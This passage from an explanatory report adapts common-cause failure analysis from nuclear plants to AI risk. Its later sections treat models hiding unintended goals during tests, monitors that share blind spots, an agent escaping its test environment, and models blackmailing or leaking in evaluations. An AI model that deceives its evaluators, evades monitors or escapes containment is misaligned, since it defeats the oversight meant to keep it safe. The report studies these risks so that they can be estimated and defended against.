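where nₖ is the number of events that failed k components. Suppose the records of many two-pump systems hold 90 events in which one pump failed and 5 in which both did. Then α₂ is 5/95, or about 0.053. The same records contain 100 failed pumps, of which 10 failed in company, so β is 0.1. Confusing the two ratios would produce an error of nearly a factor of two. The attraction of the alpha factors is that an analyst can count them straight from a list of events, without knowing how many times the pumps started successfully.

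The binomial failure rate model describes how the shared failures arise. Shocks hit the group at a rate μ, and each component then fails with probability p, independently of the others. In its later form the model also has "lethal" shocks, which arrive at a rate ω and fail everything. All m components therefore fail together at the rate

μpᵐ + ω.

Suppose seaweed clogs a plant's water intake once every ten years, and each pump independently has a 50% chance of surviving. The rate at which all the pumps fail together is 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125 per year with three pumps and about 0.0001 per year with ten. Each extra pump halves this rate, so it has no floor. Lethal shocks set a floor because they disable every pump, however many there are. If one occurs every thousand years, the rate for ten pumps is about 0.0011 per year, nearly all of it from lethal shocks.

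An ordinary shock plays the same role as the shared trait T, since the components are conditionally independent once we know whether it has occurred. The shock rate μ is hard to estimate because it includes shocks that every pump survives, which usually leave no record. Analysts have to infer μ from the pattern of partial failures.

### Where the numbers come from

In the United States, most of the data come from a database of common-cause events that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. The laboratory's analysts read plant failure reports and decide which failures to count as a single common-cause event. This takes judgement because two pumps seldom stop at the same instant, and a report may describe one pump that failed and another that was vibrating badly but still ran.

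Analysts record such doubts in an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that an event counts as zero, one, two or more failures. If the vibrating pump had a 30 per cent chance of failing when the plant needed it, the vector would be (0, 0.7, 0.3), meaning a 0.7 chance of one failure and a 0.3 chance of two. Adding up the vectors from all the events gives the counts nₖ, which is why official tallies contain fractional entries such as 63.6 failures. Analysts must also adjust records from a plant with four pumps before using them for a plant with two.

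The counts are still too small to use alone, so analysts start from a prior, a range of plausible values that reflects wider experience, and update it with the records for the component in question. The choice of prior matters most where there are few records. Until recently the NRC's estimates used one generic prior for every kind of equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that separate priors for pumps and generators average 40 to 70 per cent lower than the generic one, while the prior for strainers is two to three times higher. The higher figure for strainers is plausible because debris from one surge of dirty water can block several of them.

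Ma and colleagues also give a typical current value of α₂, 0.0107, for a pair of motor-driven pumps failing to start, based on data from 2006 to 2020. About one failure event in 93 therefore disables both pumps. That corresponds to a beta factor of roughly 0.02, well below the 0.1 in the example above. Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.01 would then fail together two or three times as often as independence predicts, depending on how the plant tests them. If each pump failed with probability 0.001 instead, the same α₂ would make joint failure 12 to 22 times as likely as under independence, so common causes can produce most joint failures of reliable equipment even when the beta factor is small.

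Before doing any of this, an analyst can check whether a shared failure needs detailed analysis. NUREG/CR-5485 supplies deliberately cautious values for this screening. For a redundant pair, the probability that both components fail from a shared cause is set at roughly 0.05 to 0.1 times the probability that a single component fails. If the shared failure makes no difference to the plant's total risk even at that level, the analyst can leave it out.

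Industries without a large event database often use a checklist. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has one that covers factors such as the channels' physical separation, the diversity of their designs and staff training. The assessor adds up the points and reads off a beta factor, between 0.5 and 10 per cent depending on the score and the type of equipment. Unlike an industry average, the result reflects the plant's own defences. But the conversion from points to percentages rests on expert judgement.

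### A test on simulated plants

Real data are too thin to reveal the true probability of common-cause failure, so it is hard to tell which model estimates it best. In *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, Kelly and Hemphill (1988) instead simulated failure records from plants whose true rates they had set. They varied the size of the group, the rate of shocks, the chance that a shock fails a unit and the length of the record, and ran each combination 1,000 times. They called an estimator reasonable if, in at least 95 per cent of the samples, its estimate was between one-fifth of the true probability and ten times it.

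The simulated records often contained as few common-cause failures as real ones. In one setting with three units, 762 of the 1,000 histories contained none, although shocks were striking the units throughout.

Nearly every method gave reasonable results for groups of three, but the beta factor gave estimates that were far too high for larger groups. It uses one number for every kind of shared failure, so an event that disabled two units out of five raised the estimate for the loss of four or five just as much. When each shock had a 50% chance of disabling a unit, the beta factor's estimates averaged 15 to 27 times the true probability. They were thousands of times too high in the worst five-unit cases and up to 100 million times too high for groups of nine. These extreme ratios occur for very rare combinations of failures, where almost any estimate based on ordinary failures will be far too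 high.

The binomial failure rate model did very well when the simulation followed its assumptions and the analyst could identify the lethal shocks. Versions that did not separate out lethal shocks could underestimate the risk. When Kelly and Hemphill added failures that did not fit the binomial pattern, two of these versions estimated the chance of losing all five units at about a fifth of its true value. Sparse data could also make the calculation fail. If the only shared failures on record involve exactly two units, the basic version estimates p as zero, which would mean that shocks never cause a unit to fail.

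The multiple Greek letter model and direct counting had the smallest errors when there were failures to count, but both gave a probability of zero when there were none. Starting from a prior avoids the zeros, but the priors in the study tended to make the estimates too high.

Kelly and Hemphill recommended the beta factor for preliminary screening, where an overestimate does little harm, and direct counting where the data are good enough. They thought the choice of model mattered less than the shortage of reliable records, and had the impression that plants were making no organized effort to collect such records.

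The NRC's database has since partly answered that complaint, but new events are becoming rare. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 in 2017–2020, or about 3 a year. The number of complete failures fell from 25 to 2. The decline may reflect better maintenance and design, but it leaves less data for estimates. The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025, and Ma and colleagues warn that meaningful estimates may eventually need a new method.

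### Ratios borrowed from other plants

In all the ratio models, an analyst multiplies the failure probability of the plant's own pumps by a ratio from the whole industry. This works only if the ratio is roughly the same at every plant, even where the pumps are much better or worse than average. O'Connor and Mosleh list this assumption first among the models' limitations in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*.

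Kelly and Hemphill pooled the records of three simulated plants with very different failure rates and used the pool to estimate the risk at each. For the plant that had contributed the least data, every method overestimated by a factor of more than 300 the chance that four particular units out of five would fail together. They also note that analysts in practice leave plants with no common-cause failures out of the pool, which raises the estimates further.

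Even an accurate count of failures can mislead if the plants test their equipment differently. If operators test one of two standby pumps and it works, they can infer that no shared cause has disabled both, so a test of one pump is also a check for shared failure. Plants that stagger their tests therefore get more of these checks from the same number of pump starts, and the same list of failures implies a lower probability of shared failure. For two pumps, the formula for staggered testing gives roughly half the probability that the formula for testing both together does. Stott and colleagues argue that analysts had wrongly treated the alpha factors themselves as independent of the testing scheme. This mattered at NASA, whose Constellation spaceflight programme required alpha factors for equipment that has little in common with a reactor's standby pumps.

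The US database groups failures by reactor unit, but a safety analysis may also need the chance that generators at two neighbouring units on the same site fail together. Ma and colleagues expect that the existing ratios would usually be too high for this, because equipment at separate units tends to have weaker links. The NRC accepts that uncertainties in its modelling can lead it to overstate the potential for common-cause failure, which could affect its decisions. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but it can still lead a plant to spend money on the wrong repair.

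### Bringing the cause back in

A beta factor of 0.1 measures how often pumps fail together but doesn't identify the cause. A damp room and a careless crew could both produce the same value, so an engineer can't use it to estimate what a plant would gain by drying the room. The standard models also assume that every component in a group is equally exposed to every shared cause.

O'Connor and Mosleh drop that assumption by estimating a separate ratio for each coupling factor. In their worked example, a cooling system needs one of three pumps and a generator to power it. Pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a room, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. With invented data, about 3.9 per cent of pump failure events are shared between pumps 1 and 2, and only 0.1 per cent between pumps 1 and 3.

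The whole system fails with probability 0.000167, compared with about 0.00005 if all the components were independent. About 70 per cent of the total comes from one basic event, the loss of both generators to a shared cause. The pumps account for little of the increase over the independent case, and having three of them does not protect against losing both generators.

The NRC has adopted a related method, the causal alpha factor, mainly for judging incidents. When one pump fails because of poor maintenance, inspectors want to know how likely poor maintenance was to make the other fail too. The ordinary alpha factor averages over all causes, including ones unrelated to the incident. The causal version sorts events into five groups of causes and calculates the ratio within each. For motor-driven pumps failing to start, Ma and colleagues give 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347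 for the environment, against 0.0107 overall. The overall figure is lower than these three because it is a weighted average that includes the other two groups, which pull it down.

Splitting the data this way assumes that each failure has one identifiable cause. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) doubt this in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, a critique from EPRI and the reactor company Westinghouse. They repeat an example from an earlier NRC guide in which a pump failed because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, and the damp reached the controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. The database accepts only one cause per event, and analysts do not always choose consistently. One event appears as an installation error in the common-cause record and as an inadequate procedure in the records of the individual failures, which puts it in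 two cause groups.

The finer division also leaves very little data in each cell. Wishart and colleagues find that about a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the 95th percentile is more than twenty times the median. Five per cent have an error factor above 10,000. They would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and ask experts for one instead. Ma and colleagues, who present the causal factors, also prefer the component-specific factors for now, because the causal estimates mix data from dissimilar equipment and the database's causes often do not match the faults that inspectors are assessing.

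Extreme environmental stress, such as a rush of debris into the water intake, stands out from the other causes, with a two-component alpha factor of 0.219 compared with an all-cause prior of 0.0205. Wishart and colleagues argue that such events should be left out of the ratio, because it spreads them evenly over all the occasions when the plant might need its pumps, while they actually come with the storm or debris that caused the emergency. They would include the storm itself in the model and make the equipment failures depend on it. For Fukushima Daiichi, that would mean a basic event for a wave higher than the seawall, with separate probabilities of losing the pumps, generators and switchgear once the water had come over.

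## How do analysts find shared causes before putting numbers on them?

Engineers first add the dependencies they know about to the fault tree, then use ratios such as the beta factor only for the rest. If a storm has its own basic event in the tree, the analyst has to exclude storm failures from the beta factor, or the calculation counts them twice. An NRC guide accordingly defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes do not appear in the model as basic events. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, and whether a failure qualifies depends on how detailed the tree is. For example, when two pumps share a power supply, a power cut that stops both is a common-cause failure, and belongs in the beta factor, only if the tree leaves out the supply.

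### Dependencies inside and outside the design

NUREG/CR-5485, the guide that describes the two relief valves, calls a dependency intrinsic if it follows from the system's design and extrinsic if it does not. Intrinsic dependencies take several forms:

- Functional requirement: the state of one component determines whether another has to work, or how hard. A standby pump has nothing to do until the main pump stops.
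- Functional input: one component cannot work unless another does. An electric pump stops when the power fails and can run again when it returns.
- Cascade: one component's failure breaks another. A surge from a faulty power supply can burn out a pump's motor, and repairing the supply does not mend the motor.
- Shared equipment: several components need the same one, as two pumps on one power supply do.

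Extrinsic dependencies come from the environment or from human action. Vibration from one machine can damage its neighbour, and one crew can make the same mistake on both relief valves.

Design drawings show most intrinsic dependencies, so the analyst can put them straight into the fault tree. Suppose two pumps each fail independently with probability 0.01, and the power supply they share fails with probability 0.001. The supply then appears twice in the tree, once under each pump. The probability of losing both pumps, either because the supply fails or because each pump fails independently, is about 0.0011. Squaring each pump's total failure probability (about 0.011) gives 0.00012, which is about nine times too low because it treats one power cut as two independent ones. Fault-tree software avoids this error by reducing "the supply fails AND the supply fails" to "the supply fails", but only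 if the analyst has given the supply the same name in both places.

Analysts can also include some extrinsic dependencies in the tree, such as a flood or a known calibration error. There are too many possible mistakes and local hazards to draw them all, so analysts cover the rest with the beta factor and its successors.

### Which components belong together

Checking every pair of components for a link becomes impractical as a model grows. A model with five parameters has ten pairs, while one with ten parameters has forty-five, which Jackson and colleagues consider a strong reason to keep AI risk models small. Engineers instead list what each component has in common with the others: its type, maker, function and location, the procedures for running and testing it, and the people who maintain it. Components that share enough of these form a common-cause group, a set that one cause could plausibly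 disable together. Under NUREG/CR-5485, identical active components that back each other up always form a group. Components of different designs can count as independent, unless they contain identical parts.

Analysts still have to judge how much components must share to belong in the same group. The US industry standard lists four coupling factors (service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance), but analysts have no guidance on how to weigh them, according to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*. For instance, there is no rule for when a different manufacturer justifies splitting a group. Some analysts have defined too many groups because they feared missing something. At one site with five diesel generators, the NRC's models had seven overlapping groups for each way a generator could fail, which risked counting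 the same shared failures several times. The agency now proposes one group in each reactor unit's model.

Its proposed rule is to group redundant components if analysts use the same failure data for each of them. The rule is easy to apply, but it can separate components that have a lot in common. A backup generator of a different type may have its own failure data and still share a maintenance crew with the main generators, and the NRC accepts that leaving it out of their group understates the risk. Components of different designs can also share a part. At one plant in 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The NRC still advises against modelling such shared parts separately, because there is too little data, and would treat them as an uncertainty in the result.

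For software, the list of things to compare has to change because putting two copies of a program in separate buildings does not protect them from a bug. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe a software failure as a hidden defect activated by certain operating conditions, called the trigger. One developer can put the same defect into several controllers, which then fail together only if they meet the trigger together. In their software checklist, they therefore replace physical separation with similarity of inputs. They also let a component belong to more than one group. If three controllers follow the same procedures and two of them share a location, the three form one group and the two form another, each with its own beta factor.

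### Defences against a cause and defences against coupling

Analysts next compare the possible causes of failure with the plant's defences. In a cause-defence matrix, each row is a cause, each column is a defence, and each cell records how well that defence works against that cause. For a diesel generator, one row might be water in the fuel, with marks under tank drains and fuel sampling. A coupling-defence matrix lists the same causes against measures that keep them from affecting several generators at once, such as separate fuel tanks, different crews, or tests on different days. If a cause has an empty row in both matrices, nothing in the plant is designed to stop it.

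Beta alone is a poor guide to whether a defence is worth having, because the two kinds of defence affect it differently. In the earlier example, separate crews could halve the two pumps' beta factor from 0.1 to 0.05 by turning half of their shared failures into single ones, while each pump fails as often as before. Better maintenance that halves failures of every kind cuts shared failures just as much but leaves beta at 0.1. If a plant halves only the failures its pumps do not share, it becomes safer, but beta rises to about 0.18.

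Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, drew up a similar matrix for AI. It shows which of seven AI safety techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from human raters, another AI, or a supervisor weaker than the model. In the matrix, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including one in which the model pretends early in training to have the goals its developers want. An engineer would put the three in one group. But debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, shares only one weakness with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. Both fail if the model applies its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

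Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some cells in their matrix are open to dispute. They mark iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. Those two cells matter because Dung and Mai rank the technique among those with the fewest weaknesses. The matrix also omits how likely each condition is, so a technique with one common weakness can be worse than one with three rare ones.

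### What could the four prerequisites share?

The same procedure works for the four-part scenario, with prerequisites in place of components. The entries in the illustrative table below show what one could plausibly argue about each source, not what experiments have found. "Raises" means the source could make the prerequisite more likely, and a dash means there is no obvious link.

| Candidate source | Unintended goal | Recognises tests and behaves well | Carries out a long plan | Safeguards do not stop it |
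|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | unclear | raises | raises | either way |
| A learned goal | same thing | raises | may raise | raises |
| Training data | raises | raises | raises | may raise |
| Reward signal | raises | raises | raises | – |
| Evaluator | raises | raises | – | raises |
| Developer | either way | either way | either way | either way |

A more capable model should be better at spotting tests and at long plans. It may also be better at getting round safeguards, but Touzet and colleagues note that advances in AI could improve cyber defences as well as attacks, so the net effect on safeguards could be in either direction. An unintended learned goal is itself the first prerequisite, and it could also give the model a reason to behave well in tests and avoid the safeguards. Training data could include descriptions of AI tests as well as worked examples of long tasks.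 The reward signal, the score that the model receives in training, might favour both finishing long tasks and looking good to the grader.

The evaluator is the person or AI model that does the grading. If its grades are mistaken, training can reinforce the wrong goal, and if its tests all look alike, the model being tested can easily recognise them. If the developer also uses the evaluator as the monitor after deployment, it is likely to miss any behaviour it misjudged in training.

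Every entry in the developer's row is "either way", so the row doesn't help the analyst form groups, just as a shared owner doesn't help group the pumps in a plant. The row becomes useful only when the analyst breaks "developer" down into more specific causes, such as a rushed release or a small safety team.

The other rows suggest overlapping groups of prerequisites. Capability links the second and third, and the evaluator links the first, second and fourth, so the second belongs to both groups, as a controller can in the software example. The rows themselves also overlap because some sources act through others. The developer chooses the data, the reward signal and the evaluator, and these shape the model's capability and goals. An analyst who entered training data and general capability as separate shared causes would count much of the same influence twice.

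One solution is to work at a single level and add an earlier source only where it has effects that don't pass through that level. Capability and goals are the better level for estimating a probability, because researchers can in principle study them in the finished model. Training data would then need a separate entry only for effects that capability does not account for, such as those of a published description of the monitor's weak points that happened to be in the data. Earlier sources are more useful for prevention, because a developer can correct a reward signal directly.

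Correcting the reward signal is a defence against a cause. Nearly all the defences against coupling are in the last column, because the safeguards are the only part of the scenario that developers can build separately from the model. For example, they could grade the model with one AI system and monitor it with another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that agents built on one model tend to fail together, so a second copy of the same monitor would add little. Even monitors from different companies might have learned from much the same public text, just as the two types of pump had the same kind of packing.

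The dashes need as much justification as the other entries. Analysts often get their parameters from separate experts or data, which makes it easy to treat the parameters as independent. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends treating independence as a substantive assumption instead of a convenient default. For instance, the dash under the reward signal would be wrong if the developer had trained the monitor with the same faulty scores.

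### Four links that look like correlation

In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 models have an unintended goal, 20 recognise tests and behave well in them, and 10 meet both conditions. Analysts can tell from these figures that the two prerequisites are correlated, but not why, and they need to know why to change the tree correctly.

A shared trait could explain the figures. Suppose 40 of the 100 models have the trait, and each prerequisite holds in half of those 40, independently of the other, and in none of the rest. In the tree, each prerequisite becomes an AND gate over the trait and a further event with probability 0.5. The trait appears twice, like the pumps' power supply, so multiplying the prerequisites' marginal probabilities would count it twice. Counting it once gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 that both prerequisites hold.

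The same figures could arise without a shared trait if one prerequisite causes the other. A model with an unintended goal may behave well in tests because of that goal. Suppose half of the 20 models with such a goal do so, and 10 of the other 80 behave well for unrelated reasons. Good behavior in tests, the second prerequisite, then needs an OR gate in the tree with the inputs "the goal led to it" and "it arose some other way". The probability of both prerequisites is still 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

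A survey of these two prerequisites alone could not show which explanation is right, but an experiment might. If developers could prevent the unintended goal from forming and change nothing else, the share of models that recognise tests and behave well in them would stay at 20 per cent under the shared-trait explanation, but fall to 12.5 per cent if the goal had been the cause. The scenario would be impossible either way because it requires the goal, but the difference would still matter for other dangers that good behaviour in tests can hide.

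Sometimes one prerequisite can be met only if another is. Suppose the analyst had worded the second one as "the model hides its unintended goal during tests". A model cannot hide a goal it does not have, so every model that meets this condition is among the 20 with such a goal. If 10 models meet it, the probability of both prerequisites is 0.10, the same as the probability of the second alone. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 would wrongly give 0.02. The analyst can either drop the first prerequisite as a separate input, or keep it and use the second's probability among models with the goal, which is 0.5.

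Needing and causing also differ in what happens after a repair. If the hiding needs the goal, as the pump needs electricity, removing the goal stops the hiding. But an effect that the goal caused can remain after the goal is gone, like the burnt-out motor. For example, if the goal led the model to learn a habit of behaving well in tests, the habit might remain after developers remove the goal.

The safeguards have a functional-requirement dependency because they have nothing to stop until the model attempts something harmful. The 0.2 for the fourth prerequisite must therefore be the chance that they miss a harmful attempt, given that the model makes one. Records from ordinary use would not be enough to estimate that chance if almost none of the models in them had attempted anything harmful.

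Finally, two prerequisites may be one event under two names, such as "the monitor misses the behaviour" and "the behaviour gets past the monitor". If the event's probability is 0.2, entering both in an AND gate and multiplying wrongly gives 0.04. Merging them avoids this error. To check whether two prerequisites are distinct, analysts can look for a case where one holds and the other does not. "The model outwits the monitor" is distinct from "the monitor misses the behaviour", because a monitor that someone has switched off misses the behaviour without being outwitted. But outwitting the monitor requires that it miss the behaviour, so the two are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities would also be wrong.

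An analyst who turns a description of an incident into a list of conditions can easily create duplicates. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, using the example of a security test in which an agent found a way out of its closed environment. The agent kept going past the intended limits and affected real systems without permission, and the incident also exposed weak oversight. They place one part of the incident at each level, which is useful for diagnosis because each level has its own remedies. But if an analyst treated the four parts as independent inputs to an AND gate, the resulting probability would be far too low, since the agent could hardly have affected outside systems without first getting out.

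*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) leaves out steps whose ways of failing repeat those of earlier steps, as well as steps whose outcome would send an attack down a different path. These rules keep a model simple, but the remaining steps can still be affected by a shared cause. For example, a more capable AI may find every step of an attack easier, even if the steps are distinct and come in a fixed order.

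It is best to look for duplicates and needs before traits, because duplicates and needs both produce strong correlations. An analyst who has not removed them may invent a trait to explain a correlation that comes only from wording.

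## Does general capability supply several prerequisites at once?

General capability could be a shared trait in the four-part scenario, since it should help a model both recognise tests and carry out long plans. Researchers can look for such links by giving many models the same tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Given a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, an analyst can work out how few numbers per model would reproduce most of the table. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second that accounts for the most of what remains. Factor analysis is similar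 but covers only the variation that the benchmarks share.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. On it, 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation. In random data of the same shape, it would rarely account for more than 15 per cent.

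Other analyses also find one large dimension, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent usual for general intelligence in people. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at only about half. That analysis uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty benchmarks into a single scale. These benchmarks are more varied, covering vision and game playing as well as science and code, and many scores are missing, so the analysis fills the gaps with estimates.

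The size of the first dimension depends on which tests and models the analyst includes, and the number of further dimensions depends on the analyst's rule for keeping them. Zhu cites a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors and one by Maimon and colleagues that found eight. Scores on some pairs of tests are barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although it included pairs of tests for which as few as five models had scores on both.

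A single dimension in the scores could reflect one underlying ability or several that developers improve together. Epoch AI describes a world for each case and notes that both would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises all the scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but the scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers invest in them all.

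Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software on their own but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and it thinks Anthropic gave them this profile on purpose. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

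For a threat scenario, the two worlds differ in whether developers can improve one of the required capabilities without improving the others. In the contingent world, the shared cause would be the decision to train for everything. A company could decide not to train a model for long unaided tasks, and the model would then be unlikely to meet the third prerequisite, however well it did at science. In the deep world, any general improvement would also make the model better at long tasks, whether or not the developer wanted it.

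### Do the prerequisite abilities rise with capability?

The evidence is clearest for long tasks. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step use of software tools, and these correlate with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to finish it. In its earlier data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

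The same update shows that progress is uneven. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because developers can train them on such tasks with automatic rewards. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may therefore become capable of a harmful plan that consists mostly of checkable steps well before one that depends on judgement.

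Recognising tests is less closely tied to capability. Researchers usually measure this recognition by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newer release did better in every family of closed models. But newer releases differ in their training as well as their general capability.

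Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried to separate these influences using 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. On the same size trend, a hundredfold increase would add about 0.14, less than the largest gain from instruction tuning. Instruction tuning also makes a model more useful for practical work, so it could itself be a shared cause of the second and third prerequisites.

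The models recognised tests partly by their format. When Nayan and colleagues varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. Those models had learned what a benchmark question looks like, which would not help them recognise a test disguised as ordinary work. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may rely less on format.

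Situational awareness is a model's ability to know what it is and what circumstances it is in. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on it conflicted. Scores on one widely used test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, correlate moderately with MMLU scores, which the review takes as a reason to doubt that the test measures situational awareness specifically. If the test partly measures general knowledge, the scores correlate partly because both tests measure the same ability.

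Stealth matters for the fourth prerequisite because an AI that leaves few traces is harder for safeguards to stop. *StealthBench* (2026) tested eight models as autonomous hackers and found that skill at solving tasks was largely independent of skill at solving them discreetly. All eight solved more tasks overall than they could solve without recklessness. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points, for a model too weak to do much damage, to 36 points for a much more capable one. *StealthBench* suggests that none of the models had been trained with a penalty for leaving evidence behind. If so, a developer could add that penalty without making a model more capable, and these results would be a poor guide to models trained with it.

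Some scenarios also need physical steps, such as obtaining equipment or growing a pathogen, where skill with text and code should help less. We have little evidence for measuring this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates how much harm AI could add through cyberattacks, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set a threshold with the same method.

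### Do more capable models misbehave more?

The first prerequisite concerns a model's goals, and general capability might make it more or less likely to be met. Misbehaviour in tests is an imperfect sign of an unintended goal, but researchers can count it.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. They scored safety by how often the model avoided doing so, and measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models released in 2024–25, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44, meaning that the more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more. The more capable models also tended to do better on a set of retail tasks, with a correlation of +0.60 between capability and success.

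The link between capability and misconduct weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 new models and −0.16 in the pooled group of 40. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the original and pooled correlations runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so the data do not establish a real change. Capability's correlation with a second measure of safety, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), rose from +0.08 in the original group to +0.34 in the larger one.

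Differences between developers were easier to see. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking for each of six developers' models. It was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how the models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaking, and for more than half on jailbreaks. Two models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA could differ greatly in safety. However, each developer contributed only a few models, and these exams may miss the kind of capability that matters for acting independently.

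*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a similar result in a different setting, in which twelve models ran competing simulated businesses and wrote to one another. A model's earnings when it ran a business alone were uncorrelated with how often it misbehaved, and the more capable models did not single out weaker ones.

Blackmail tests are becoming less informative about whether capability correlates with unintended goals. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4-nano took no misaligned action in any of 24 conditions, with 20 attempts at each. When every model scores zero, the scores have no variation to correlate with capability. These models may have better goals, but developers may also have trained them against well-known scenarios like these, or the models may have recognised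 the test. If more capable models are better at recognising tests and behave well when they do, the correlation between capability and observed misconduct will understate the correlation between capability and unintended goals.

On this evidence, capability alone would justify a smaller correction to the independent estimate than the strong trait T, which made the scenario about 37 times as likely. Suppose capability raises the second and third prerequisites as much as T did, and the first and fourth are independent of it and of each other. All four then hold with probability 0.123 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0049, about three times the independent figure. If recognition of tests depends only weakly on capability, with a probability of 0.35 when capability is high and 0.15 when it is not, the result falls to 0.0026. The numbers are still invented, but a factor of two or three fits the evidence better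 than a factor of 37, unless something else also links the prerequisites.

### Many models and one model

Most of these correlations compare models of different sizes and release dates, whereas a developer deciding about deployment has one particular model. A correlation across models need not remain once that model's capability is known. Imagine 200 models, half of them small and old, half large and new:

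| | Small and old | Large and new | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recognise tests | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Carry out long plans | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Do both | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Would do both if independent | 1 | 49 | 32 |

Across all the models, 50 have both abilities, whereas 32 would if the abilities were independent. The correlation between the abilities is 0.375 overall but zero within each group. Finding that a model of unknown size recognises tests is evidence that it is large, and hence that it can carry out long plans. If the developer already knows that the model is large, the finding gives no further evidence about whether it can carry out long plans.

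For a large model, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An analyst who also applied the correlation of 0.375 would get 0.57 and count capability twice, because each 0.7 already reflects it. Using the figures for all 200 models would be a bigger mistake, giving 0.16 without the correlation and 0.25 with it. The 0.25 is correct for a future model that is equally likely to belong to either group. Analysts therefore need the correlation when forecasting, but when they assess a finished model they need probabilities that fit that model.

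Two abilities can also be negatively correlated within a group but positively correlated across all models. Suppose that developers of large models tend to concentrate on one of the two abilities, so that only 42 of the 100 large models have both, fewer than the 49 expected under independence. Across all 200 models, 43 would still have both, well above the 32 expected under independence. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that the abilities tend to occur together, although a large model with one ability is less likely to have the other.

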